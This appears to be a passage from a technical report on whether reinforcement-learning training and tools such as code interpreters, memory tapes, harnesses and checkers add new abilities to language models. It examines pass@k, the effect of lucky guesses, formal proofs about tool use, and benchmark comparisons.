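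In a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions, the largest changes from training were in late layers and affected about ten features. The features that grew stronger mostly responded to arithmetic symbols, the start of a new step and the marks around formulas. The team then artificially added these features to the starting model. Under strict grading, which required both a correct answer and the right format, its accuracy rose from 5% to 19%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Accuracy changed much less when the grader ignored the format, so this part of the gain came mainly from correctly formatting answers that the model could already work out.

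Longer training did more. After 2,000 further steps, accuracy under the lenient grading rose from 30% to 41%, which formatting cannot explain.

Du and colleagues then took a pretrained maths model of the same size and found 29 school maths problems that it got wrong before training and right afterwards. Both times, the model gave only its most probable response. When they sampled the pretrained model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29. It was right in 23.5% of single attempts and solved 60% of the problems within four attempts.

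Training clearly made an existing ability more reliable on these problems. But the problems were fairly easy, and a model that succeeds almost a quarter of the time is far from the limit of its ability. Even if the 29 problems were a random sample, solving all of them would be compatible with the model being unable to solve up to 10% of such problems.

### A few borrowed words

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used harder problems and changed the text as the model wrote it. They took Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, and gave it reasoning training without any teacher's solutions. They tested the model before and after this training on 120 AIME problems, with at most 8,192 tokens per attempt.

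One intervention was power sampling, which makes probable responses even more probable. At the setting used, a response twice as probable as another became 16 times as probable. If training only sharpened the pretrained model's existing preferences, power sampling should have produced a gain similar to that from training.

Another intervention ran both models side by side. It used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, and the pretrained model wrote the rest. The table shows single-attempt accuracy, measured over 16 samples per problem.

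| How the response was written | Correct |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 10.0% |
| Pretrained model with power sampling at selected positions | 9.8% |
| Pretrained model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same opening, with the pretrained model's own top choice wherever the two disagreed | 14.7% |
| Pretrained model, with the trained model's top choice wherever the two disagreed | 18.4% |
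| Trained model | 19.3% |

The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens in the mixed responses, but those tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain. "Alright", its usual opening, recovered 35% on its own. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit of the model's later choices.

In one example, a problem has two overlapping families of solutions. The pretrained model added them up without accounting for the overlap, while the trained model and the mixture of the two models both checked for it. The pretrained model could evidently do the algebra, but it was less likely to make the check.

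Power sampling brought no gain on these problems, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the sharpening theory. But the method itself may have worked badly on long responses, since standard power sampling left 22% of responses without a final answer, compared with 12% for ordinary sampling. On the easier MATH-500 set, power sampling improved results by 2 to 4 points, though reasoning training improved them much more.

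The results also don't show that the pretrained model already had the whole ability. A mixed response had about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model chose roughly 250 of them, and each choice affected everything that followed. The mixed responses were also almost twice as long as those from the pretrained model alone, which gave the model more written steps to work with.

With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. The mixture can therefore keep much of the trained model's accuracy while producing a wider range of solutions, but it requires running both models for every token. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found may be an effect of current training methods, not an unavoidable result of greater accuracy.

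### How far guessing can go

Almost all this evidence relies on pass@k, which counts lucky guesses as solutions. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guesses at random from these 1,000 answers has this chance of solving a problem within k attempts:

1 − 0.999^k

A program that guesses AIME answers at random would have a 0.1% chance of solving a given problem with one attempt, 22.6% with 256 and 64.1% with 1,024. On a 30-problem AIME, it would solve about 19 problems with 1,024 attempts at each, as many as the trained model solved in the comparison by Yue and colleagues.

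Real models guess differently. They often repeat the same wrong answers, which makes a lucky hit less likely, but they may also favour plausible numbers, which makes it more likely. Yue and colleagues tried to rule out guessing by removing 12 of the 30 problems because the model could occasionally answer them without any working. The curves still crossed on the other 18. The researchers also read the working for the hardest problems that each model had solved, and found at least one valid solution in five of the six clear cases for the pretrained model and four of the six for the trained model.

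Judging the working is sometimes hard, though. One solution that the paper prints as correct is to a problem about how many residents of a town own all four items on a list. The model correctly answers 73, but only because two mistakes cancel out. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later gets 805 instead of 905. The method is sound, but a strict marker would reject the working.

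Guessing is easier still when there are fewer possible answers. *Beyond Pass@k* describes a set of probability problems whose test answers take only 30 different values. A model trained to follow instructions solved every problem with 8,192 attempts at each, but randomly guessing among those values would solve over 99.9% of them with only 256.

### Repairs to pass@k

One way to improve on pass@k is to count an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, as Wen and colleagues proposed in 2025 with CoT-Pass@k. According to Wu and colleagues, reasoning training looks better on this measure than on ordinary pass@k. But the result depends on the grader. If a model makes thousands of attempts at a problem, even a grader that seldom accepts bad reasoning will eventually accept some, and the problem will be wrongly counted as solved.

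*Beyond Pass@k* proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Suppose one model is right half the time on every problem, while another is always right on half the problems and always wrong on the rest. Both score 50% with one attempt. But the first model's Cover@τ is 100% at τ = 0.2 and 0% at τ = 0.8, while the second's is 50% at both. Raising τ therefore shifts the measure from breadth (how many problems a model solves at least occasionally) to depth (how many it solves reliably).

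Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of this measure:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ

As k grows, more of the weight falls on values of τ near zero. At k = 256, more than 92% of it falls on values below 1%, so the score mostly reflects whether a model ever succeeds.

The starting model, which had already learned to follow instructions, covered 14.9% at τ = 0.2 and 1.1% at τ = 0.8 on five kinds of maths problem that differed from those in training. Training with GRPO raised these figures to 22.7% and 12.0%, and a variant that encourages more exploration reached 33.6% and 23.3%.

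These results show that training improves reliability, which Yue and colleagues also accept. The results leave open whether the trained model can do anything new, because a model that succeeds by valid reasoning once in 50 attempts counts as a failure at τ = 0.2. For that question, it makes more sense to set τ just above the rate of lucky guesses. With 1,000 possible answers, a threshold of 1% is ten times the rate of random guessing but still counts one success in 50 attempts.

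Tasks that nobody can solve by guessing avoid most of the problem. A program that passes a thorough set of tests, or a proof that a proof assistant accepts, is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

### What would show a new ability

Suppose a puzzle takes 20 steps, and the pretrained model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole puzzle about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model solves it 36% of the time. The pretrained model could already do every step, but the whole solution was out of practical reach. Wu and colleagues suggest that something like this may explain ProRL's gains on the graph puzzles.

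Whether this counts as a new ability depends on whether the claim is about single steps or whole solutions. It is reasonable to say that the pretrained model could not solve the puzzle within 1,000 attempts, but misleading to say that training taught it a new kind of reasoning.

Good evidence that training produced a whole solution the pretrained model could not produce would start with a task whose answer is hard to guess. The pretrained model should get a prompt that works well for it, enough tokens to finish, and a grader that accepts any sensible format. It should fail in many thousands of attempts, and the trained model should succeed often, for example in one attempt out of five. The training should include no solutions from a teacher. The number of attempts during training also matters, because a model that practised a type of problem 100,000 times has had far more tries than a pretrained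 model that gets 256.

Showing that reasoning training adds a new kind of step would take more evidence. Researchers would have to identify an operation that the solution needs and show that the pretrained model almost never performs it correctly, even when the prompt sets up exactly that step. Zhang and colleagues come closest to this test, but the pretrained model might also have made many of the choices they borrowed, only less frequently.

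### From small models to the largest ones

All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most of the training was on maths. Some of the arguments apply to models of any size. GRPO gets no signal from a group of attempts that all fail, even in a large model, and pass@k scores include lucky guesses no matter who trained the model.

The measured balance between gains and losses may not hold for larger training runs. These can include far more attempts at each question, and success on some problems can help the model solve harder ones. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of attempts per question from 8 to 32, the trained model's pass@k improved slightly at high k but remained below the pretrained model's. They leave open whether much larger runs would close the gap and put the trained model ahead. More training can also hurt performance. In a run that Wu and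 colleagues tracked, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's pass@256 on olympiad problems fell from 88% to 80% over 300 steps.

Training at the largest companies may combine rewards with written solutions, tools and long tasks in which the model learns from feedback during the task. Each of these can bring in outside information, so a gain over the pretrained model would not show what rewards alone contributed. Companies seldom release the pretrained versions of their leading models, so outside researchers usually can't run the comparison.

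## Tools that compute and store

The models in the previous section had no tools during testing. A code interpreter can run a calculation that would take a model millions of written steps, and a file can hold far more text than a model can read at once. A tool that only computes or stores cannot supply a fact about the world, so any gain must come from faster computation, larger memory or the training that taught the model to use the tool. This section compares systems with and without the tool, although some studies also change the model's weights.

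### Tools that a slightly larger model can absorb

*When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents a recurrent model as a finite-state controller, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The controller reads the input from left to right and updates its state at each symbol. Then, at each step, it outputs a token, sends a command to a tool, or halts. When a tool replies, the controller updates its state again. A model with B bits of memory has at most 2ᴮ states.

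Some tools are finite-state machines themselves. One example in the paper has a single bit of memory. The bit starts at 0 and flips at every 1 in the input, so it records whether the number of 1s is odd or even. The controller can send "query" to read the bit or "flip" to change it.

A larger controller can do the same job without the tool. Its states are pairs (s, m), where s is a state of the original controller and m is a state of the tool's memory. It works as follows:

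1. For each input symbol, it updates s by the controller's rule and m by the tool's rule.
2. Where the original controller would output a token, it outputs the same token and updates s.
3. Where the original controller would send a command, it looks up the tool's reply and new memory in a fixed table. It updates both s and m, and sends nothing.

The table is finite because the tool has a finite list of commands and a finite list of replies. At every step, the pair matches the states of the original controller and tool, so the output is the same. If M is the set of the tool's memory states, the number of states grows by a factor of |M|, which takes log₂|M| extra bits of memory plus a small constant. With the one-bit tool, a controller with 1,000 states becomes one with 2,000.

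The baseline in this proof is the best possible controller with log₂|M| extra bits of memory. A particular trained model may have no memory to spare, and the number of extra bits can be large. For example, a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory that takes its commands one keystroke at a time is a finite-state tool, but a controller would need 128 billion extra bits to simulate it.

### A tool with unlimited memory

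Zubić and colleagues then give the controller a tape, an endless row of cells. The tape starts with the input on it. The controller can read the current cell, write a symbol in it, or move one cell left or right.

With these commands, a controller can simulate any Turing machine. It stores the machine's current state, whether to read, write, move or print next, and at most one symbol from the tape. For each step of the machine, it reads the current cell, looks up the machine's rule for the current state and that symbol, writes the new symbol and moves. The number of states the controller needs depends on the machine but not on the length of the input.

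The controller with a tape is therefore Turing complete, meaning that some controller of this kind can compute any function a program can compute. Without the tape, it can solve only the finite-state problems from the section on complexity theory.

Every real tape is finite, so a controller with enough memory could hold its contents. In practice, the theorem is about where the memory is and how much there is. Zubić and colleagues say that the tape moves working memory out of the model without eliminating it. They also set no limit on the number of tool calls.

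### Comparing two strings

The disadvantage of working without the tape is easiest to see in the simple task of deciding whether two n-bit strings are equal. The input is u#v, where u and v are the two strings.

To check whether u and v are equal, a controller without tools has to store u while it reads v. There are 2ⁿ possible strings u, so if the controller has fewer than 2ⁿ states, two different strings, u and u′, must leave it in the same state. It will then give the same answer to u#u and u′#u, although the first pair is equal and the second is not. The controller therefore needs at least 2ⁿ states, or n bits of memory.

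One fixed controller with the tape works for every n. It marks the first unmarked bit of u, moves to the first unmarked bit of v, compares the two, marks the bit of v and moves back. For strings of 1,000 bits, this takes about two million moves but removes the need for 1,000 bits of memory in the controller.

Unlike most separations for scratchpads, this one doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture. But 1,000 bits is very little memory for a modern neural network, so the strings would have to be much longer before the limit mattered.

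### Computation hidden in the interface

The absorption proof fails if the tool's memory is finite but its interface is not. Zubić and colleagues describe two ways this can happen.

First, a tool might set its memory by an arbitrary rule when it receives the input. A single bit could then record whether the program in the input ever halts, which no ordinary program can determine in every case. Such a tool would be as powerful as one of Turing's oracles, despite having only two memory states.

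Second, a tool might accept commands of any length and do any amount of work on them. A Python interpreter that keeps no data between calls can still run a long program within one call. Judging how much a tool contributed therefore requires looking at what it does with each request as well as what it stores.

### Transformers working in a loop

These theorems apply to recurrent models, which compress all earlier input into a fixed amount of memory. A transformer can attend to every earlier token, so its scratchpad already works somewhat like a tape. Merrill and Sabharwal used it that way in their proof, but they let the network's numerical precision grow with the length of the text.

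In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) keep the precision fixed and allow inputs of any length. They prove, for example, that no single such transformer can do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even with a scratchpad. The sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on all have different answers, but the transformer eventually cannot tell the inputs apart, because rounding makes its position codes repeat and can reduce its attention to individual tokens to zero.

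The result depends on how one models the transformer. Qiao and colleagues cite a construction by Li and Wang in which a transformer with a fixed number of bits is Turing complete under different assumptions.

An agent built from such transformers is also provably Turing complete. The agent has a memory and runs in a loop. One transformer selects the next action and another carries it out, although a single network can do both. Simple programs fetch text from the memory, write the result back and check whether to stop. Each pass through the loop carries out one step of a Turing machine, so the transformers write only short outputs.

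An experiment with ordinary language models tested whether the loop helps in practice. The team wrote 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. In one condition, the model received the whole expression and could write out its reasoning before answering. In the other, the same model chose which operator to apply next, and a program fetched that operator and its two numbers. The model then calculated the result, and another program put it back into the expression. The programs did no arithmetic and gave the model no feedback on whether it was right.

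On expressions with 30 operators, the loop raised accuracy by 23 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM-4.5-Air. Across all lengths, GLM-4.5-Air's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. Its mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, but cases where it ran out of tokens or answered in an invalid format rose from 11 to 90. On short expressions, the loop sometimes did no better than the single attempt, or did worse, because a mistake in any of the extra steps makes the final answer wrong.

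The weights were the same in both conditions of this experiment and no new information came in, so the loop and the stored expression produced the gain. A likely reason is that the model only had to work out one small sum at a time. The theorem about unlimited inputs probably doesn't explain the gain, because an expression with 30 operators is very short. The agent also made many calls to the model while the baseline made one, and Qiao and colleagues did not give the baseline equal computation.

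### Models with fixed memory learn to use a pointer

State-space models are a family of recurrent networks that process long texts with less computation than transformers, because their memory stays the same size. Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) prove in *To Infinity and Beyond* that, even with an unlimited scratchpad, a model with fixed memory fails beyond some size at tasks in which the number of likely answers keeps growing with the size of the problem. Examples include adding longer numbers, sorting longer lists and fixing bugs that require more changes to the code.

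A model that has 1,000 bits of memory and does not sample at random can give at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different answers, or about 10³⁰¹, because its state after reading the question determines everything it will write. Pairs of 400-digit numbers have about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sums, so the model must get almost all of these additions wrong. A longer scratchpad doesn't help, because the model's memory holds only 1,000 bits of what it has written.

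A single tool call doesn't help either. Even if a calculator returned the whole sum, the model would have to read all of it before copying it out, and the sum doesn't fit in its memory. With repeated calls, the model can fetch each digit and write it before fetching the next.

Malach and colleagues also prove that a model with fixed memory can learn any computable task of this kind, and handle problems far larger than those in training, if it has a suitable memory tool and suitable training examples. Their proof uses a learning method that matches strings against the training data, so the theorem doesn't cover the usual way of training networks.

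In the experiments, a tool let a model place pointers in the text, move them one token at a time and read the token under each one. The training examples spelled out every step of the procedure, including each pointer movement. After training on sums of up to five digits, Mamba, a state-space model, added 1,000-digit numbers without error. The LSTM, an older recurrent design, did the same, but transformers with the same training failed on longer sums. Without the tool, or with only one call to it, the models could handle sums little or no longer than those in training.

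The table shows results on other tasks for Mamba and Pythia, a transformer. Each entry gives the largest problem on which the model's accuracy was at least about 5%. In the logic task, the model evaluates a network of AND and OR operations, using a search tool instead of the pointers.

| Task | Largest in training | Mamba | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by a one-digit number | 10 digits | 1,000 digits (100%) | 20 digits (79%) |
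| Multiplying by a two-digit number | 10 digits | 1,000 digits (100%) | 14 digits (12%) |
| Logic network | 10 nodes | 1,000 nodes (98%) | 1,000 nodes (5%) |
| Tower of Hanoi | 8 discs | 12 discs (49%) | 8 discs (100%) |

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three rods. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves needed, from 255 for 8 discs to 4,095 for 12. The results on this puzzle are weaker, and they come from the best of ten training runs for each of the two models.

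In the addition and multiplication tasks, the tool only found and returned symbols already in the text, and the model worked out each digit itself. The correct 1,000-digit sums are therefore new compared with what the same architecture produced without the tool. The model did not discover the method, though, because the training examples contained the algorithm.

A more realistic test gave less one-sided results. Malach and colleagues fine-tuned 1.4-billion-parameter versions of Mamba and Pythia to fix a bug in programs of up to 16 files. Pythia did better on small programs, while Mamba did better on programs larger than those in training, but only when trained on examples of running the code and editing it repeatedly. When trained to read everything once and then write all the changes, Mamba failed on large programs.

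### The random-oracle argument

Some researchers make the stronger claim that a code interpreter gives a language model abilities it could never have with text alone. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, offer what they call the first formal proof. They count a response as within a model's reach only if its probability is at least ε, the threshold from the first section. They claim that for some problems, a model with a tool can reach every response it can reach with text alone, as well as some it cannot.

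Their example uses a random oracle, an imaginary device that answers each new query with m random bits and gives the same answer if the query is repeated. A model that can consult the device copies the answer, but a model without it has to guess, which lowers the probability of a correct solution by a factor of 2ᵐ. For 256 bits, the probability falls to about 10⁻⁷⁷ of its value with the device, far below any reasonable threshold.

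Lin and Xu describe the random oracle as an idealisation of real hash functions such as SHA-256, which turn any text into a scrambled string of fixed length. But SHA-256 is a public algorithm, and hashing a short text with it takes roughly two thousand simple operations on 32-bit numbers. A model could in principle carry these out in a very long scratchpad, so the argument that a text-only model can only guess doesn't apply to SHA-256.

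A true random oracle's answers don't follow from the question or from any program, so this report classes it as an information tool. The proof shows that a model cannot guess random bits it hasn't been given, which also follows from the data-processing inequality. It doesn't show that a Python interpreter, whose output follows from the program it runs, lets a model reach answers it couldn't reach through text alone.

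The other half of the proof has a gap. Lin and Xu argue that the model with the tool can still reach everything the text-only model can, because it can choose not to use the tool. This shows only that each text keeps a probability above zero, while the theorem is about probabilities above ε.

A model that sometimes calls a tool has less probability left for solutions in plain text. Suppose ε, the threshold for counting a solution as within reach, is 0.001, and the text-only model writes a certain solution with probability 0.0015. If the tool user calls the interpreter in half of its attempts and otherwise behaves the same, the probability falls to 0.00075, and the solution is no longer within reach. A model that never called the tool would avoid this loss but gain nothing from the tool.

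After the proof, Lin and Xu conclude that some responses have a positive probability only with the tool. Their formula contradicts this, since 2⁻ᵐ times a positive number is still positive. The theorem on support preservation in the previous section has the same problem.

### Ten million cases in a few dozen tokens

Lin and Xu's other theorem, which concerns the number of tokens a solution takes, has a firmer basis. Suppose a problem requires checking every whole number up to ten million. A Python program can do this with a loop of a few dozen tokens. A model that writes out every check in its scratchpad at ten tokens each needs 100 million tokens, about 6,000 times the 16,384-token limit in Lin and Xu's experiments.

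In general, a program's length hardly changes with the number of cases, while a written calculation grows in proportion to it. So for any token budget, there is a problem large enough that the written calculation doesn't fit but the program does. Lin and Xu conclude that some methods are practical only with a tool.

The theorem compares two ways of carrying out the same method, so it doesn't rule out a shorter method. For example, a model can divide once to find that 1,428,571 numbers up to ten million are divisible by 7. Anyone who claims that a text-only model could not reach an answer within its budget needs some reason to think no such shortcut exists.

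Counting tokens can also understate the work a computation takes. One of Lin and Xu's examples is a single line of Python that solves a system of 1,000 linear equations with 1,000 unknowns. But the system has a million coefficients, which have to reach the interpreter somehow. If they are in the prompt, they count towards the budget by Lin and Xu's own definition. If they are in a file, the tool reads them so the model doesn't have to. Running time doesn't count, so a loop over 2¹⁰⁰ cases, which no computer could finish, counts the same as one over ten million.

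Under these conditions, the interpreter provides a speed-up like the one from ACA₀ in the section on logic. A long enough scratchpad could contain every answer the interpreter gives, but a model with 16,384 tokens and no shortcut could not derive some of them.

### A trained tool user against an untrained text model

Lin and Xu also trained Qwen3-8B, an open model that already writes long scratchpads, using reinforcement learning on 10,000 maths problems with access to a Python interpreter. They compared it with a text-only model on three sets of problems, giving each model up to 256 attempts per problem and 16,384 tokens per attempt.

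The largest set was the 512 hardest problems in the Omni-MATH collection that a program could reliably grade. The tool-using model solved 51.3% of them with one attempt, and the text-only model solved 35.9%. With 256 attempts, the figures rose to 82.0% and 68.4%. The tool-using model solved 79 problems (15.4% of the set) that the text-only model missed on all 256 attempts, and it missed 9 (1.8%) that the text-only model solved.

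The curves didn't cross, unlike those Yue and colleagues found for reasoning training without tools. The nine lost problems also show why the gap in the proof matters. Some losses may be due to chance, but adding a tool doesn't guarantee that a model keeps every solution it could find before.

The comparison is seriously confounded because the two systems differ in their training as well as their tools. Lin and Xu describe the tool user as trained with reinforcement learning and the text-only model only as Qwen3-8B. They had also trained a text-only version on the same problems, but apparently didn't use it here.

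The confound affects one of Lin and Xu's main conclusions, that the interpreter helps with abstract reasoning. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how far standard algorithms could solve each problem. Their evidence is that the tool user led by about 9 percentage points at 256 attempts even on the lowest-rated problems. But extra training is an obvious alternative explanation for a lead on problems that hardly need computation.

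Training alone probably doesn't explain the whole lead, because in experiments by Yue and colleagues, training raised accuracy with one attempt but lowered it with 256. Those experiments used different models, though, so they can't replace the missing comparison.

### Separating the tool from the training

To separate the effect of the tool from the effect of training, researchers need to test the model before and after training, both with and without the tool. All four conditions should have the same starting weights, problems, number of attempts and token limit. Comparing the two trained conditions shows what the tool adds after training, and comparing the two conditions without the tool shows what training adds to ordinary reasoning.

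Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) came close to this design in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They tested four setups: the starting model with text alone, the starting model prompted to use code, a version trained on text, and a version trained with an interpreter. On the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, using code raised pass@k, but as the number of attempts grew, the untrained setups caught up with the trained ones or overtook them. These results suggest that much of Lin and Xu's lead at 256 attempts came from the interpreter, although the test was small and used a different model.

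In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report accuracy for all four conditions on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems. They trained two Qwen3 models to imitate solutions by a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, and then used reinforcement learning. The table shows average accuracy. The scores after training are averaged over eight attempts per problem, each limited to 80,000 tokens and 128 tool calls. The scores before training come from a separate test that appears to have used four attempts per problem.

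| Model | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B before training | 54.3% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3 4B after training | 58.5% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3 30B before training | 66.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3 30B after training | 71.0% | 82.5% |

Training alone raised the smaller model's score by 4.2 points and access to Python alone lowered it by 4.0, but the two together raised it by 17.0. After training, the model scored 12.8 points higher with Python than without it, using the same weights. For the larger model, this difference was 11.5 points.

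The untrained models hardly used the Python tool. The smaller one averaged 0.07 calls per attempt, and the larger one made almost none. Their scores with Python therefore measure the effect of mentioning the tool in the prompt, and show little about how much using it could have helped.

A late tool call can fail because the interpreter runs the program as written and cannot correct a wrong formula. In one counting problem, the untrained 30-billion-parameter model worked out in its scratchpad that the answer was 2,420 ÷ 32, or 75.625, which cannot be a count. It then wrote its only program, which made the same mistaken assumptions and rounded the result down to 75. The model gave 75 as its answer, but the correct answer was 88.

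A text-only baseline can also be too weak if the model has learned to rely on the tool. When Cheng and colleagues trained the smaller model only on solutions that used Python, its accuracy without Python fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. It still wrote programs, made up their output, and ran out of tokens in 44% of its attempts. Adding ordinary written solutions to the training data restored most of the lost accuracy.

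The fairest text-only baseline is a model given the same amount of training without tools. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes this kind of comparison for models that grade other models' answers. With the same training data and settings, graders that could run code did better than text-only ones, most clearly on mathematics and on checking whether an answer followed instructions.

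### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

The software around a model, called its harness, can make a large difference to its performance even with the same weights and no added calculator or interpreter. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules a system has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, at a cost of about $19,000.

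The harnesses differ in what the model can keep from one request to the next. In the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it chooses to. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning, in a form outsiders can't read, and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. With either harness, the model learns about a game only by playing it, so better storage is the most likely reason for the 37-point difference.

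TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. On the 167 combinations of game and reasoning level that it solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter, so a larger token budget does not explain the higher score.

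An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a similar effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes keeping the model's reasoning between requests and condensing long conversations. OpenAI changed both settings together, as the Provider Adapter does, so the headline result doesn't show how much each one contributed.

Storage doesn't explain all of Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, despite the headline in TNW, because Astra still led by 62.7% to 7.8% when both models ran in the Standard harness. Many reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness.

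## Tools that supply facts or check answers

Better storage let GPT-6 Astra make more use of what it had already seen in a game. But no amount of storage would let a model work out how many letters came to a particular address today, because someone has to count them. Search engines, instruments, people and some checkers can supply facts like this. When a company announces that its model has discovered something with such tools, the information that came from outside the model matters a great deal.

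### Facts that processing cannot supply

Suppose a model knows only that between 0 and 63 letters arrived in the mail, with every number equally likely. It has six bits of uncertainty about the count. A longer scratchpad, a code interpreter or a thousand samples would not reduce that uncertainty, because of the data-processing inequality. A person who counts the letters and types "39" removes all six bits. A camera in the letterbox or a web page where someone has posted the count could do the same.

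People can also help a model without giving it new facts or premises. A mathematician's advice to look for a counterexample may save the model days of searching, much as the definitions from Boolos's proof did for the theorem provers.

Access to more documents does not always help. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that agents with an offline archive of mathematics papers did no better than a basic agent with few tools on OEIS Open, a set of 492 unproven conjectures about number sequences. The papers dated from 2022 or earlier, so the models had probably seen many of them in training, and any paper with a full solution would already have settled the conjecture.

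Luebbert describes a test in which research agents, including Claude and GPT, had to collect genetic sequences from a public virus database. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. After her team gave them a dedicated retrieval tool, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The agents could already fetch data by their own methods, so the gain came from more reliable access to the facts. A model with no access to the database would be a much weaker baseline.

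### When a tool returns something false

An information tool can also introduce errors. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on its own, and a search engine returns correct answers to 90 of the 100 questions and false answers to the other 10. If the model copies whatever it receives, its score rises to 90. But if the false answers are spread evenly across the questions, eight of them replace answers the model had right, and the total score doesn't show these losses.

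In an experiment by Adamczewski and Bloom, a tool gave agents false figures for how much of a $300 budget they had spent. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so the tool used those of a model that turned out to cost about half as much. When Astra had spent $300, the tool showed about $160 spent and $140 left. Adamczewski and Bloom say that Astra paced its work by these figures and might have behaved differently with the true ones. They corrected the costs afterwards but did not repeat the run with a correct tool, so the size of the effect is unknown.

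A tester can measure such effects by changing one value in a real tool reply, as in the altered-step tests for scratchpads. It makes sense to report results separately for questions the unaided model answers correctly, because those are the answers a false reply can make wrong.

### How to trace a conclusion to its inputs

The same idea works for true inputs, and it gives a general procedure for finding out where a conclusion came from:

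1. Log every input and when it arrived. This includes the prompt, worked examples, files, search results, error messages, hints from people and any choice that a person made among the outputs.
2. Remove one input, or replace it with irrelevant text of the same length, and run the system again with the same budget.
3. Repeat both versions often enough to tell a difference from luck. Then put the input back and remove the next one.

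The third step takes many runs but is hard to avoid. If a system succeeds in all six runs with a certain document and in none of six without it, a split this clean would have a 1 in 924 chance of occurring if the document made no difference. If the system succeeds in one of three runs with the document and in none of three without it, the single success would have been equally likely to occur in either group if the document made no difference, so the test doesn't show whether the document helped.

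Removing inputs one at a time can also miss a source. If two web pages contain the same fact, a tester who deletes only one will see no change and might wrongly conclude that the model didn't need the fact. The tester has to delete both. An agent with a live internet connection may still find a third page, so it's better to use a frozen archive.

It is harder to test whether an answer came from the trained weights, because nobody can delete one document from them and rerun the model. The usual substitute is to check whether the model's training data ends before anyone published the answer. If it does, the answer cannot have come from a published source in that data. This check does not rule out unpublished material, which may have reached the company that trained the model earlier.

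### What a yes-or-no reply contains

A checker that only accepts or rejects an answer provides at most one bit of information per reply, and usually far less. It provides a full bit only if both replies are equally likely. If 1 in 100 attempts passes, the average reply carries 0.08 bits.

A checker can supply a complete answer through many small replies. Suppose it holds the answer key to a problem whose answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that knows no mathematics could submit 0, then 1, then 2, and so on, and would reach the answer after about 500 attempts on average. The answer came from the key, so this checker is also an information tool.

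Lean, a widely used proof assistant, checks proofs without an answer key. Its error messages give more detail than its pass-or-fail verdict, but both follow from the submitted proof and the rules of Lean's logic, so Lean adds computation rather than outside facts. That computation can still be very useful to a model that has written a long proof and can't reliably find the gap in it.

A laboratory test may also return a plain yes or no, but the prompt and weights need not determine the result. If biologists put a stretch of DNA into bacteria and find that the bacteria copy it into RNA, they have learned a fact about the world. So whether a checker has added facts depends on what determined its reply, not on the reply's length.

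Even a perfect proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. In a report on ten earlier results from OpenAI, SiliconANGLE (2026) says that Lean removes the need to trust the model, but that a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement means what the open problem asks.

### Keeping the best of many samples

The simplest way to use a checker is to draw n samples from a model, score them all and keep the best. This can shift the model's output distribution only up to an exact limit.

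Give each possible response a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's own responses that score lower. If no scores are tied, the rank of a single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of n samples ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. The rank of the best sample therefore has density n × u^(n−1), compared with a density of 1 for a single sample. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is the average logarithm of this ratio:

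∫₀¹ n u^(n−1) ln(n u^(n−1)) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000, the formula gives 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats, or about 8.5 bits. Tied scores make the shift smaller, so the formula is an upper limit for any scoring rule, whether the scores come from a proof checker, a laboratory or random chance.

Selecting one of n samples can make any single response at most n times as probable. The 1,000-token argument from the first section has a probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶, so selecting from 1,000 samples would raise it to at most 1.7 × 10⁻⁴³.

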